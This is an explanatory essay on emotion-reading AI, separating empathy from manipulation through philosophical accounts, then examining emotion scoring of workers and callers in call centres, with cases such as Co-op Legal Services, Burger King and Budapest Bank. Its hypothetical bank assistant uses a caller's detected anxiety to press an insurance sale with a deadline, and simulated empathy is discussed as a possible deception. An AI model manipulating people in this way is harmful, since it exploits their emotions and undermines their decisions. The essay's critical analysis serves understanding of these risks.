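# AI that reads emotions and persuades in workplaces, classrooms and commerce: when empathy becomes manipulation

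## What separates understanding people from manipulating them

Emotion AI is software that infers a person's emotional state from voice, face, body signals, text or behaviour. Companies apply it to phone calls, staff messages, lessons and shopping. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, similarly adjust their replies to signs that a user is worried, pleased or in a hurry. Reading someone's feelings accurately can make a service kinder and clearer, but it can also make it easier to get that person to buy, stay or comply. Philosophers have argued at length about where help ends and manipulation begins.

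A customer phones her bank about a fee and reaches an automated assistant. She speaks fast and asks the same question twice, and the software rates her as anxious. The assistant can then slow down, drop the jargon and repeat the fee in plain figures. Or it can tell her that an offer on an insurance policy ends tonight, because anxious callers tend to accept whatever promises relief. Both responses rely on the same detection and differ only in how they use the result. It is harder to judge an assistant that slows down, reassures her, and brings up the policy once she has relaxed.

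Rosalind Picard, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, named the research field behind such software in a 1995 technical report and a 1997 book, both called *Affective Computing*. The book defined the term as computing that relates to, arises from or deliberately influences emotion, so influence was part of the definition from the start. Picard argued that emotion plays a part in intelligent decisions, and that a computer that ignores its user's frustration serves that user badly. In 2009 Picard and Rana el Kaliouby founded the company Affectiva, which grew partly out of research on helping autistic people read expressions and later sold advertisers measurements of viewers' faces.

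### Understanding without caring

Psychologists divide empathy into parts. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person feels or wants. Affective empathy is sharing the feeling, as when someone winces at another's injury. Empathic concern is wanting the other person to fare well. Among friends the three usually occur together, which is why "she understands me" sounds like praise, but a person can easily have one without the others. A confidence trickster needs to understand a victim's loneliness to exploit it, and the trick works better the more accurate that understanding is. A devoted parent can want the best for a child and still completely misread what the child feels.

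Cognitive empathy produces a belief about someone, such as "this caller fears losing money," but the belief doesn't determine what to do with it. It is a reason to speak more slowly if the goal is to inform her, and a reason to give her a deadline if the goal is to meet a sales target. Getting better at forming such beliefs makes either goal easier to reach but doesn't determine which one is pursued.

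Some researchers think this gap is dangerous in machines. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argued in *Science Robotics* that work on artificial empathy concentrates on its cognitive and performative side, overlooks feeling, and so promotes "sociopathic behaviors". Their remedy is a machine that is itself vulnerable and fully empathic. This is an argument, not an experimental result. A less ambitious answer starts from the premise, in Schaich Borg and Read's *What Is Required for Empathic AI?*, that different applications need different empathy-related capabilities. By that reasoning, the bank's assistant needs to recognise confusion in order to explain a fee, but it need not feel anything. Whether the caller benefits depends mostly on what the bank built the assistant to achieve.

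Employers used displays of concern long before they could automate them. In *The Managed Heart* (1983), the sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term "emotional labour" for managing the emotions one shows or feels as part of a paid job. Hochschild studied flight attendants, whose airline wanted them to be warm towards every passenger, and bill collectors, whose employers wanted them to sound alarming. Some workers only put on the expression ("surface acting"), while others worked themselves into the feeling ("deep acting"). Hochschild worried that people who do this all day lose touch with what they feel. Using software to show warmth avoids that harm, but it also removes a safeguard, because a human agent who finds a script cruel can soften it or refuse to read it.

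### Persuasion, nudging, deception and coercion

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper largely from Google DeepMind, uses persuasion as an umbrella term for influence on a belief or action that the target can, at least in theory, resist. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that instils a false belief. Coercion instead uses "irresistible incentives", such as a threat of violence, and its victim usually understands the situation.

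A bank whose AI assistant sells insurance can persuade, deceive, manipulate or coerce a caller. If the assistant explains what the policy covers and excludes, it persuades her rationally. If it invents a deadline, it deceives her. If the deadline is real but trivial, and the assistant dwells on it because she scored as anxious, most people would call that manipulation even though every sentence is true. If the bank freezes her account until she buys, it coerces her.

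Real conversations mix rational persuasion with manipulation. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, a fitness coach may cite solid evidence about exercise and shame a client about their body in the same session. They hold that rational persuasion can involve emotion, since good deliberation takes relevant emotions into account. They also hold that an argument made in technical language the listener cannot follow is disguised manipulation.

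Nudging is hard to place among these terms. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the word for subtle, non-coercive influences deliberately built into a choice to help people choose better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which the philosopher Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, gives the example of a surgeon who cites a 90 per cent survival rate instead of a 10 per cent fatality rate because patients are then more likely to agree to the operation. Defenders of nudging point out that the surgeon has to frame the figure somehow. The entry counters that passengers in a crowded subway car will inevitably bump into one another, but that does not entitle a man to bump his rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Philosophers have not agreed on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. Emotion AI makes the problem more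 acute, since an assistant can choose a different framing for each caller based on how she sounds.

Manipulation needs a more specific definition than any influence that falls between rational persuasion and coercion. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, rejects that broad definition with an example that goes back to Noggle. A candidate who dresses up for a job interview neither argues nor coerces, and hardly manipulates anyone.

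### Four accounts of manipulation

Manipulation is hard to define because its familiar tactics differ so much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists ten, including charm, exaggeration, guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure and making someone doubt their own judgement. Some trick the target, while others wear them down.

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define online manipulation as using information technology "to covertly influence another person's decision-making", by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Influence is covert when the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. The bank example fits this definition well because the caller does not know that software scored her voice, or that the score prompted the talk of a deadline. The definition also explains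 why people who find out later feel tricked, and it separates manipulation from argument and threats, which are both made openly.

The main objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden is that some manipulation is visible. In one example from Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation*, a father tells his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip knowing exactly what he is doing. In another, a marketing expert approaching thirty recognises the baby-product advertisements targeted at her across the internet and tries to ignore them, but begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk also argues that if manipulation must be successfully hidden, a target who sees through the trick has not been manipulated, so whether a company manipulates depends on how alert its customers are. Regulators who accept this view will tend to educate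 the public when they should restrain the company.

Defenders of the view that manipulation must be hidden could require only an attempt at concealment. Klenk grants that this would remove the complaint about alertness, though Susser and his co-authors insist that the concealment must succeed. Defenders could instead require the manipulator to hide an intention rather than the influence itself, but a teenager who nags for a telephone hides neither. They could also reclassify the open cases, saying that the father coerced his daughter if she could not resist, and that she merely acted on a bad reason if she could. This is consistent, but it requires people to stop calling a guilt trip manipulative, and few will. Hiddenness seems to be a common feature of manipulation that makes it seriously worse, but not an essential one.

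Noggle looks instead at the state of mind that the influence produces. *Manipulative Actions* (1996) proposes that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulation is the attempt to make them fall short of those ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it settles on something of little relevance to the choice, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. This account is useful for emotion AI because it does not condemn every appeal to feeling. If an assistant makes a caller afraid of a fraud in progress on her account, her fear suits the situation, whereas fear produced by exaggerating a small risk to sell insurance does not.

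Nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail are hard to explain as ways of inducing a mistake, because their victims may have no false beliefs or inappropriate feelings. In a 2025 book, Noggle replies that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. On this view, trickery and pressure both induce a mistake. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen has questioned whether pressure works that way, and the question is still open.

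Philosophers also disagree about whose ideals count. Noggle's original account uses the influencer's own, so Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls it influencer-centered, and also ranks it as the most significant account of its kind. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard. The choice matters for software because a sales model may have no opinion on how afraid a caller ought to be. In that case, an influencer-centered account cannot be applied unless it considers the opinions of the people who deployed the model.

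In his own account, Klenk avoids that problem by considering why the influencer chose the method. His paper on online manipulation sets two conditions. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to them any reasons they may have for doing so. Klenk first called this careless influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) he changed the word to indifference, since manipulators often plan with great care and are indifferent only to whether their method reveals reasons. The blog essay also drops the requirement of human intention. A subscription that is hard to cancel has the function of locking customers in, and a video recommender has the function of holding attention, whatever any particular engineer intended. On this view, even a politician who offers sound reasons is manipulating if they offer them only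 because those reasons happen to win votes.

The definition is strict when applied to the bank. If the company tuned the assistant on completed sales, then sales explain both why it mentions the deadline and why its tone is soothing. Critics will say that this makes almost everything manipulation, and the definition does cover parents who coax small children and designers of well-meant nudges. Klenk accepts this but replies that he uses the word without moral judgment, so whether a given manipulation is wrong needs a separate argument. He also concedes that avoiding sweeping too many generative AI systems into the category remains a key challenge. Another critic, Franke, linked the view to positive liberty, the ideal of freedom as rational self-mastery, which has a bad record of letting authorities decide what a person "really" wants. In *Liberty, Manipulation, and Algorithmic Transparency*,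 Klenk (2024) denies the link and adds that, even if it held, the usual danger would not follow. The definition's breadth is a more serious problem, but the definition has a practical merit, because outsiders can often learn from documents what a company optimised a system for, whereas they can rarely discover anyone's intentions.

Sunstein, a legal scholar, defines manipulation in terms of people's capacity for reflective choice. *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) calls an action manipulative if it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" that capacity, while *Defining Manipulation* (2025) refers to influence that "does not respect" it. Klenk criticises the 2015 definition because people often have excellent reasons to respond without reflection, and because "sufficiently" assumes an unstated theory of proper influence. For example, a passenger who screams at a driver to brake does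 nothing wrong, even though the scream does not engage the driver's deliberation. The newer definition fits this case better, since the passenger can respect the driver's judgement without having time to consult it, but "respect" is no easier to measure than "sufficiently".

Sunstein replies that an approximate definition of manipulation will do for legislation, and he doubts that any precise one will capture the everyday concept. In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (2025), he warns against vague or overbroad laws and recommends starting with a ban on the most egregious practices, some of which he compares to theft. The European Union had already settled on its own wording in its 2024 law on artificial intelligence.

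The account of manipulation that engineers adopt changes what they build. Klenk imagines a digital health assistant that goes through a user's purchases and tells them, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal". The rebuke is open, though the user may not know that it draws on their purchase history. Noggle would judge it by whether the meal warrants shame, and Klenk by whether the assistant produced it to show the user a reason or because shame gets results. A developer worried about hidden influence would add a notice about the data, but one worried about indifference to reasons would have to change what the system is optimised for, which takes far more work.

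### Harm in the method and harm in the result

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two ways influence can harm people. Process harm comes from the manipulative method itself, which damages a person's autonomy or the integrity of their thinking whatever the result. Outcome harm occurs when influence leads people to beliefs or actions against their interests. Rational persuasion involves no process harm but can still cause outcome harm, as when fair arguments for a healthier diet lead someone to develop an eating disorder. Manipulation always involves process harm, even when the outcome is good. If the bank frightens its caller into buying a policy that later pays for her flooded kitchen, she has suffered process harm but no outcome harm.

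El-Sayed and colleagues recommend more attention to the process of persuasion, because outcomes vary with the person and technology companies have concentrated on outcomes so far. Advice to count calories, for example, suits one user but endangers another who is already underweight. Experiments with participants can test both process and outcomes. Separating the two also makes it clearer where the risk in emotion AI lies. El-Sayed and colleagues see little inherent process harm in personalisation, since giving someone with a history of burnout the reasons to take a break is part of arguing well. But personalisation makes manipulation that is already happening more effective. An anxious person, for instance, may be more easily moved by fearmongering.

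Philosophers disagree more about whether manipulative methods are wrong than the claim of widespread consensus suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports Sarah Buss's argument that the manipulated person still makes her own choice, and that much manipulation, such as in courtship, is benign or even valuable. Cohen thinks it "implausible" that manipulation is bad at its core, given how much of it smooths over ordinary awkwardness. Sophie Gibert holds that manipulation is wrong only where it infringes some other right.

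A moderate position survives these objections. If a friend manipulates a woman out of returning to an abusive partner, the friend probably acted rightly on balance, but an honest way of achieving the same thing would have been better. The idea of process harm expresses that preference for honesty. *Evaluating Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) gives two reasons for it: manipulation insults people's dignity and agency, and it displaces the choices of those whose lives are at stake. Both reasons apply more strongly to a bank that earns a commission and has only a voice score to go on than to a friend who knows the woman and gains nothing.

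### Whether simulated empathy misleads

Even an assistant meant only to calm the caller may say "I understand how worrying this is", though on most views it has no feelings with which to understand anything. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), argue that such expressions can do real good. They focus on how recipients feel rather than on whether machines can be empathic. They cite a study in which health professionals read answers to medical questions on Reddit and rated ChatGPT's bedside manner above that of verified physicians. People often disclose more to a virtual agent than to a person because they are less afraid of judgement, and they feel as good afterwards as when they confide in a person. When Inzlicht and colleagues ran their own trials, ChatGPT did not tire, favour one ethnic or religious group, or bend rules of fairness for the person it was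 comforting.

The evidence is weaker than the praise suggests. The professionals were onlookers, not patients, as the essay acknowledges, and the trials with ChatGPT were informal. The essay also qualifies its support, calling it "dishonest and manipulative" to deploy empathic AI without telling users what it is and warning that warmth may incline people to put the interests of a system's creators ahead of their own.

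El-Sayed and colleagues are more critical of this behaviour. They write that AI systems cannot have mental states, emotions or bonds, so attempts to build rapport always risk deceiving people by implying an inner life that the systems lack. They list simulated empathy among the features that lead people to trust a system, and trust makes people as open to manipulation as to good arguments.

The two papers are closer than they look. Deception requires a false belief, and a user need not hold one if she knows she is talking to software and takes its sympathy as she would a fictional character's. Disclosure therefore answers much of the charge, but not all of it, since the marketing expert with the baby advertisements was fully informed too. Inzlicht and colleagues wonder how much ChatGPT's disclaimers about its lack of feeling matter to people. *Empathy as a predictive signal*, a short 2026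 article, suggests why they might. People value human empathy partly because it predicts closeness and future commitment, and they rate a response lower once they believe AI has edited it, since effortless or automated sympathy predicts very little. A company that wants people to value its assistant's sympathy more has a motive to draw less attention to the fact that it comes from AI.

### Five questions for a particular system

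None of the four accounts is generally accepted, but together they suggest questions to ask about a given product or experiment. A bad answer to one question is a reason to look harder at the others, but it is not enough to show that the product or experiment is manipulative.

1. Whose goal does the system serve? Skill at reading emotion is compatible with any goal, so the place to look is what the company trained, instructed or tuned the system to achieve. Goals can overlap, as when a clear explanation also keeps a customer, and the telling cases are those where they diverge.

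2. Is the influence hidden? The person may be unaware that software is inferring her mood, or know that and be unaware of the aim, or know both and not see how one leads to the other.

3. Does it work through reasons? An assistant that tells a caller what a policy excludes gives her something to weigh. A useful check is whether the same technique would work equally well on someone who had no reason to buy.

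4. Would it survive disclosure? Imagine the assistant announcing that it mentioned the deadline because she sounded anxious. Most callers would be glad to hear the equivalent about slower speech. What matters is whether she would still accept the treatment, and not merely whether it would still work on her.

5. Can the person refuse or contest it? A caller can hang up, at some cost if she needs her bank. An employee or a pupil often cannot leave, and may have no way to challenge a score that is simply wrong.

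## Call centres that score the emotions of workers and customers

Call centres suited emotion AI long before language models arrived. They record most conversations, the work is almost entirely talk, and supervisors used to judge it from a small sample of calls. Pannini and Benassi (2026) recall in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* that scholars described the operator of the late 1990s as having "an assembly line in the head". Software then routed the calls and set the pace, but a supervisor still decided how well an agent had done. Software now does much of that judging too, and often scores the customer at the same time.

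### From a recording to a score

Many systems start with a recording of both sides of a call. Software separates the speakers, transcribes their words, and measures their pitch, loudness, speed, pauses, and how often they interrupted each other. A model trained on recordings that people have labelled by ear then labels each stretch of speech, for example as "frustrated", or places it on a scale from negative to positive. Scoring speech or text on such a scale is usually called sentiment analysis. A formula then combines these results into a score for the whole call. A large language model can also score a call from the transcript alone. The employer supplies a list of questions, such as whether the agent acknowledged the caller's distress, and the model marks each one pass or fail.

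The result may go to the agent while the customer is still talking. In 2019 Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* described a call centre at the American insurer MetLife, where software from Cogito showed agents a speedometer if they talked too fast, a coffee cup if they sounded sleepy and a heart if the moment seemed to need more empathy. The result may instead appear on a manager's dashboard or be used to calculate a bonus. A mistaken result matters more to an agent when it changes her bonus than when it triggers a prompt she can safely ignore.

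An invented call shows how the errors arise. Grace grew up in Lagos and works for a broadband company in Leeds. Her customer has had no connection for nine days, has already phoned twice, and opens by shouting. Grace apologises, finds the fault, books an engineer and takes £30 off the bill. The customer ends the call calmer but understandably still annoyed, because the broadband still doesn't work.

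The software transcribes Grace's "I'm so sorry about this" as "I'm so sure about this", so it finds only four of the five phrases the company requires. The model also learned what irritation sounds like mostly from speakers with other accents, and it mistakes her firm stress and wide pitch range for impatience. The customer's mood at the end of the call makes up 40 per cent of the score, and the agent's tone and the required phrases make up 30 per cent each. The pass mark is 70.

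| | Weight | As the software scored it | Without the accent errors | Without the accent errors, and with an easy customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's closing mood | 40% | 35 | 35 | 80 |
| Agent's tone | 30% | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Required phrases | 30% | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | | 56 | 68 | 86 |

Grace did equally good work in every column. She lost 12 points because of her accent and 18 because of her customer, so she would have failed this call even if the software had understood every word she said.

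Over a month, angry customers affect an agent's score less than errors caused by her accent. Angry callers reach agents more or less at random, so across several hundred calls they lower everyone's average by a similar amount. The exception is a company that sends its worst complaints to its best agents, which makes those agents appear to perform badly. The accent errors recur on every call Grace takes, so averaging doesn't remove them. She would also struggle to find them, because the dashboard shows a score of 56 without the misheard apology that contributed to it.

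### What British call-centre workers report

Pannini and Benassi have studied how British call centres introduce such software and how it affects workers. In November 2025 they surveyed more than 700 workers across several call centres. Among agents in telecoms and finance, 81.3 per cent had their voices constantly recorded. Pannini and Benassi write that this recording "typically includes sentiment analysis", so the share of agents whose calls receive a sentiment score is probably somewhat lower. They also interviewed union representatives from eight call centres, and most of the troubling findings come from those interviews.

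Employers had a reasonable motive for buying the software, since a supervisor who hears only a handful of an agent's calls may catch the agent on a bad afternoon, while a program can analyse every call by the same standard. It can also spot problems that recur across a team and call for training. But some workers saw their scores fall after the software arrived and could not find out why. Managers and outside developers usually told them that the software analysed only the technical content of a conversation. Many representatives doubted this and suspected that it also scored tone, might be sensitive to accents, and could put neurodiverse colleagues at a disadvantage.

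These suspicions are unproven. Nobody in the study compared the scores of agents with different accents, and a fall in scores after a change of method could mean that the old method gave scores that were too high. But agents cannot check whether their scores are fair while the criteria stay secret, and the interviews suggest that many managers could not explain the scores if asked.

The union representatives also said that sentiment-related measures can change an agent's bonus, the variable part of their pay, by up to 40 per cent. If an agent could earn a bonus of £300 a month, as much as £120 of it would depend on those measures. The 40 per cent figure is the top of the range the representatives described and does not come from the survey. Representatives hear more from members with grievances than from contented ones, so the figure is evidence that some employers tie substantial sums to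 these scores, but not that 40 per cent is typical.

Some call centres let agents ask a manager to review a call that the software marked down, while others make a review hard to get. Pannini and Benassi found less hostility to the software where agents could challenge a score and a manager could correct it. They studied a small number of workplaces, which may differ in other ways, such as having better managers to begin with. The finding still fits Grace's case, since a manager who listened to her call would hear the apology at once.

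Representatives also objected to the timing, because many employers consulted them only after deciding to adopt the software, when little remained to discuss about pay or discipline. A 2024 survey on the telecoms and financial services page of Britain's Communication Workers Union found that 87 per cent of the workers surveyed did not know what data their employers collected about them, and that 95 per cent had never tried to find out how a particular technology worked.

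Italian unions have had more bargaining power. Partnership on AI's *How an Italian trade union won AI protections for call center workers* describes how the outsourcing company Konecta Italia signed the country's first company-level agreement on AI in March 2025 with SLC-CGIL, a communications union. Italian law requires employers to negotiate over new technology, and sector-wide bargaining gave the union further leverage. Britain has no law specific to AI, whereas the European Union has banned most inference of workers' emotions from biometric data since February 2025.

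### Co-op Legal Services and Burger King

Two companies have had to defend their systems in public in 2026. Co-op Legal Services, part of the British grocery and funerals group, advises clients on wills, probate and estates. Its AI system, built on OpenAI technology, records and analyses calls between staff and clients. *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026) reports a whistleblower's account, first published in the *Guardian*, that the system assesses more than 50 aspects of each call, awards a percentage and gives managers pass and fail scores. The whistleblower called the system "oppressive and dystopian". Another member of staff said that calls used to be checked occasionally for compliance, but that the system now covered every word.

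Co-op rejects that description. Its spokesman said that reviewing all conversations lets the company keep standards high, coach its staff better and meet the requirements of the solicitors' regulator. He also described the system as a way of "ensuring empathy remains at the heart of the support we provide". The company had received no formal complaint about the system, and a recent staff survey did not mention it negatively. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the system was only a couple of months old, according to Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026). The employees who did object also spoke to a newspaper anonymously, which suggests that they did not trust the company's internal channels.

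Emotion scoring could both help and harm Co-op's clients, some of whom ring about probate days after losing a relative. A program that checks whether an agent showed sympathy may well make those calls kinder, and a company that listened to only one call in a hundred would miss much of the unkindness. But Tech Times UK, citing the *Guardian*, also reports that Co-op uses the data partly to find ways to raise sales. Kindness and sales mostly go together, since a grieving client who feels understood gets better service and is more likely to buy. They conflict when a client would do better with a cheaper service, or with none, and an agent has learned from her scores which sort of sympathy leads to a sale. The reports don't show that Co-op's agents use sympathy this way, but they do show that the same recordings serve both purposes. An outsider would need to see the 50 criteria to know which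 takes priority.

Burger King's system can track something much simpler, namely when employees say "welcome", "please" and "thank you", and pass the information to managers. It starts when a customer pulls into the drive-through and stops when the exchange ends, according to Deseret News (2026), so it does not cover everything that employees say to one another. In February 2026 the chain was testing the headsets in 500 American restaurants, as Durbin (2026) reported in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*. Employees hear a voice called Patty, which runs on an OpenAI model, and can ask it how to make a menu item. Patty also warns managers when the drinks machine is low on Diet Coke or when a customer reports a dirty bathroom.

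Burger King calls Patty, its AI assistant, a coaching tool. "It's not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts," the company told the Associated Press, adding that the key words were one signal among many. The Shortcut's *Burger King has launched a war on manners* explains that a manager can ask Patty how friendly the restaurant has been. The answer describes the team rather than one person. The article also quotes the chain's digital chief, Thibault Roux, as saying the company is "iterating" on capturing tone of voice as well.

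Counting polite words is crude, but it protects workers in one respect. They know what the system counts, can say "thank you" in any accent or mood, with or without warmth, and can point out an error. Scoring tone would remove that protection, because workers would have to sound as if they meant it, which is emotional labour, and a model would determine whether they had succeeded. Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) in Washington, describes the scoring of workers' warmth as "sort of pseudoscience" in EPIC's *How fast-food workers are being ranked and reprimanded with AI* (2026), and warns that it may penalise people for accents or disabilities.

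### Can software tell how a speaker feels?

Whether it is fair to call emotion-detection software "pseudoscience" depends on what a company says its software detects. Most of the scientific argument has been about faces. Lisa Feldman Barrett, Ralph Adolphs and three colleagues, who had all started out with different theories of emotion, reviewed the evidence in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019). They examined six emotions, including anger, fear and happiness, and asked how reliably the expected expression accompanies each, how specific it is to that emotion, and whether the pattern holds across cultures and situations. Adults scowled roughly 30 per cent of the time when they were angry. That is more often than chance would predict, but a detector that relies on scowls will miss most anger. It will also register anger where there is none, because people scowl when they concentrate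 or hear a bad joke.

Other researchers see more order in expressions. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) used machine learning on six million videos from 144 countries. They found that certain expressions tend to accompany certain occasions, such as fireworks or weddings, almost everywhere. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because expressions can follow regular patterns across millions of videos even if an employer can learn very little from them about one employee at a given moment.

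Researchers who study emotion in speech usually separate arousal, or how worked up someone is, from valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is. Loudness, pitch and speed reveal arousal fairly well, but they are a weaker guide to valence because delight and fury can both make a voice loud. *Dawn of the Transformer Era in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, 2023) showed that large pre-trained speech models had become much better at valence, and traced the gain largely to what those models had implicitly learned about words. If a system relies on words to tell enthusiasm from annoyance in an agent like Grace, a misrecognised word can change the emotion it assigns to her.

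Performance also depends heavily on the recordings used for testing. Many early systems learned from actors who performed each emotion on request, and they did well on recordings of other actors, but ordinary speech is harder. In a 2025 challenge at Interspeech, a major speech technology conference, teams sorted clips of unscripted podcast speech into eight emotional categories. The leading systems scored little more than 0.4 on macro-F1, a measure that weights each category equally, penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and reaches 1 for a perfect result. Random guessing would score about 0.12. The systems did clearly better than that, but were not accurate enough to justify cutting a worker's pay on the basis of a single clip.

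A call centre's task is easier in some ways. Its system usually only has to classify speech as positive, negative or neutral, has minutes of speech per call instead of seconds, and can average scores over hundreds of calls. Models have also been improving quickly, and a current language model with an accurate transcript will seldom mistake a furious complaint for a happy call. An employer could fairly argue that the Interspeech result understates what its own system can do.

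Even better models are limited by their labels. The "correct" answers in these tests usually come from listeners who heard a clip and said what emotion it conveyed. A program that agrees with them has matched their impression, which nobody has checked against what the speaker felt. That may be good enough for customer service, where the company cares how its agent sounds to customers, but a low score for warmth means only that some listeners would find the agent cold. The listeners who label the clips may also have prejudices about accents, or find the flatter intonation of some autistic speakers unfriendly. A model trained on their labels will reproduce those judgements with the same consistency that employers gave as a reason for using the software.

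Accent can cause transcription errors even before software scores emotion. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested the transcription systems of five large technology companies on interviews with American speakers. The systems got 35 per cent of words wrong for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers. Transcription has improved greatly since then, so these are not current error rates, but the study still shows how to look for the problem. An employer could have people score a sample of calls without seeing the software's scores, then check whether the gap between the human and software scores is larger for agents with some accents than for others. That would answer the question British union representatives have been asking, and it would cost far less than the software.

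### What the tools do for agents

The best evidence that AI helps people in this work comes from a tool that advises agents instead of scoring them. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed customer-support agents whose employer introduced an assistant that suggested replies during text chats. Agents got the tool at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting. The paper's later version covers 5,172 agents, who resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour on average once they had the assistant. Less experienced and less skilled agents worked faster and gave better support. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly, perhaps because following a suggestion was quicker than composing a better answer.

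Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that customers' messages became more positive, fewer customers demanded a manager, and agents became less likely to leave. English fluency improved, particularly among international agents. The economists suggest that the model passed the unwritten knowledge of the ablest workers on to newer ones. For someone like Grace, this is close to the opposite of the scoring system, because when a customer was difficult the model would suggest a good reply, which she could refuse.

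The study also used sentiment analysis, but only to find out whether the tool worked. Errors do less harm in that use. If a program misjudges a tenth of customers' messages at random, an average over thousands of chats will still show whether customers became happier, and nobody's bonus depends on the misjudged messages. The result therefore supports using sentiment scores to evaluate a tool, but not to evaluate a person. Because the agents typed, it also provides no evidence about scoring voices.

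A field experiment published online in September 2026 in the *International Journal of Research in Marketing* comes closer to the systems in British call centres. *AI feedback helped some customer service agents in a workplace study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes the experiment. Hisham Abdulhalim, Byungyeon Kim, Elie Ofek, Adi Shalev and Talia Tron built a model that predicts customer satisfaction from call transcripts and from features such as speaking patterns, interruptions and call length. Customer surveys take time to collect and tend to attract customers who are either delighted or furious, so a prediction for every call could fill a gap.

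The experiment involved support staff at an American software company. One group received the usual coaching. Agents in the other groups could also open a dashboard with daily feedback. It showed some agents only their own predicted ratings and showed others the team's average as well. Making the dashboard available had limited effect overall. Agents who chose to look at it improved, but by less when it included the team's average.

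Two features of the study's design make that improvement hard to interpret. Keen agents may have been more likely both to open the dashboard and to improve without it. The study also measured success by the model's own predictions. If the model gives higher ratings to calls with fewer interruptions, an agent who learns to interrupt less will get a better prediction whether or not the customer is happier. Nordqvist notes that three of the authors are current or former employees of the company, but that is unlikely to explain such a modest result.

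Agents gained most when they chose to look at their own results and were not compared with the team, which is awkward for employers who rank their staff. The systems that Pannini and Benassi describe apply to everyone and can affect pay. The experiment did not test compulsory scoring of this kind, so it offers no evidence that such scoring improves service.

South Korean call-centre workers have had a worse experience of AI than the agents Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed. The research institute of the Federation of Korean Trade Unions surveyed 168 of them in late 2025 (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026). After AI arrived, 60.8 per cent said their conditions had worsened, and the average number of complaints they handled in a day rose from 8.55 to 10.08. The survey is small, comes from a union body and covers all kinds of AI, not emotion scoring in particular. But it suggests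 that agents are worse off when customers meet a bot first, since almost two thirds of the workers had dealt with complaints about the AI itself. If an agent's pay depended on her callers' mood, she would lose money when a bot had annoyed them before she picked up.

### Callers as subjects

Customers know even less about the scoring than agents do. Agents generally know that some system is scoring them, but callers usually hear only that the company may record the call for quality and training. Hungary's data protection authority addressed the omissions in this kind of announcement when it ruled against Budapest Bank in February 2022.

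The bank recorded its customer-service calls and used software to pick out keywords in the recordings and estimate each caller's emotional state. It then ranked the calls so that staff could decide which dissatisfied customers to ring back. The stated purposes were to monitor quality, prevent complaints and keep customers from leaving. Callers knew they were being recorded, but the bank did not tell them that software analysed their voices or give them an effective way to object.

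European data protection law lets a company process personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. Budapest Bank relied on that ground. The authority found that the bank had treated the required balancing of interests as a formality and had not seriously considered how the analysis would affect callers. In its own assessment, the bank had classed the processing as high-risk but proposed no real remedy. The authority fined it 250 million forints, then about €700,000, and ordered it to stop analysing emotions in this way unless it could comply with the law.

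The outcome gave few callers much to complain about, since an unhappy customer who gets a call back has probably gained something. But the bank was wrong to do this secretly. It collected a fact about each caller's state of mind that the caller had not offered and could not correct. This resembles what El-Sayed and colleagues call process harm, although the bank did not degrade anyone's reasoning. The ranking also affected customers lower down the list. Someone who calmly explained a serious problem could wait longer than someone who shouted about a trivial one, and would not know why.

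Telling customers that distress brings quicker help gives them a reason to sound distressed. Yifan Yu and Wendao Xue of the University of Texas at Austin built a mathematical model of this situation, in which a company uses emotion AI to decide which customers get limited resources such as refunds or support. The Daily Upside's *Why Customer Service Needs Less Emotionally Savvy AI* reports their conclusion that a less accurate system can sometimes leave everyone better off on balance.

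Yu describes moderate noise as dampening the incentive to misrepresent one's feelings. As an invented example, suppose a bot gives a £20 credit to any customer whose messages seem angry enough, and a mildly annoyed customer values the effort and embarrassment of faking rage at £5. If the bot detects displayed anger perfectly, faking guarantees a credit the customer would not otherwise get, so it is worth doing. If the bot is erratic, and faking raises the chance of a credit only from 40 to 60 per cent, the extra 20 percentage points are worth £4. That is less than £5, so the customer may as well be honest.

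The drawback of noise is that an erratic bot also turns away some people who really are desperate. Yu and Xue claim only that a moderate amount of noise can sometimes improve matters, and their result comes from a model, not from observing customers. Yu recommends that companies make the system's decisions fair and easy to explain, rely less on emotional data, and let human agents judge the harder cases, since people are better at recognising irony and context.

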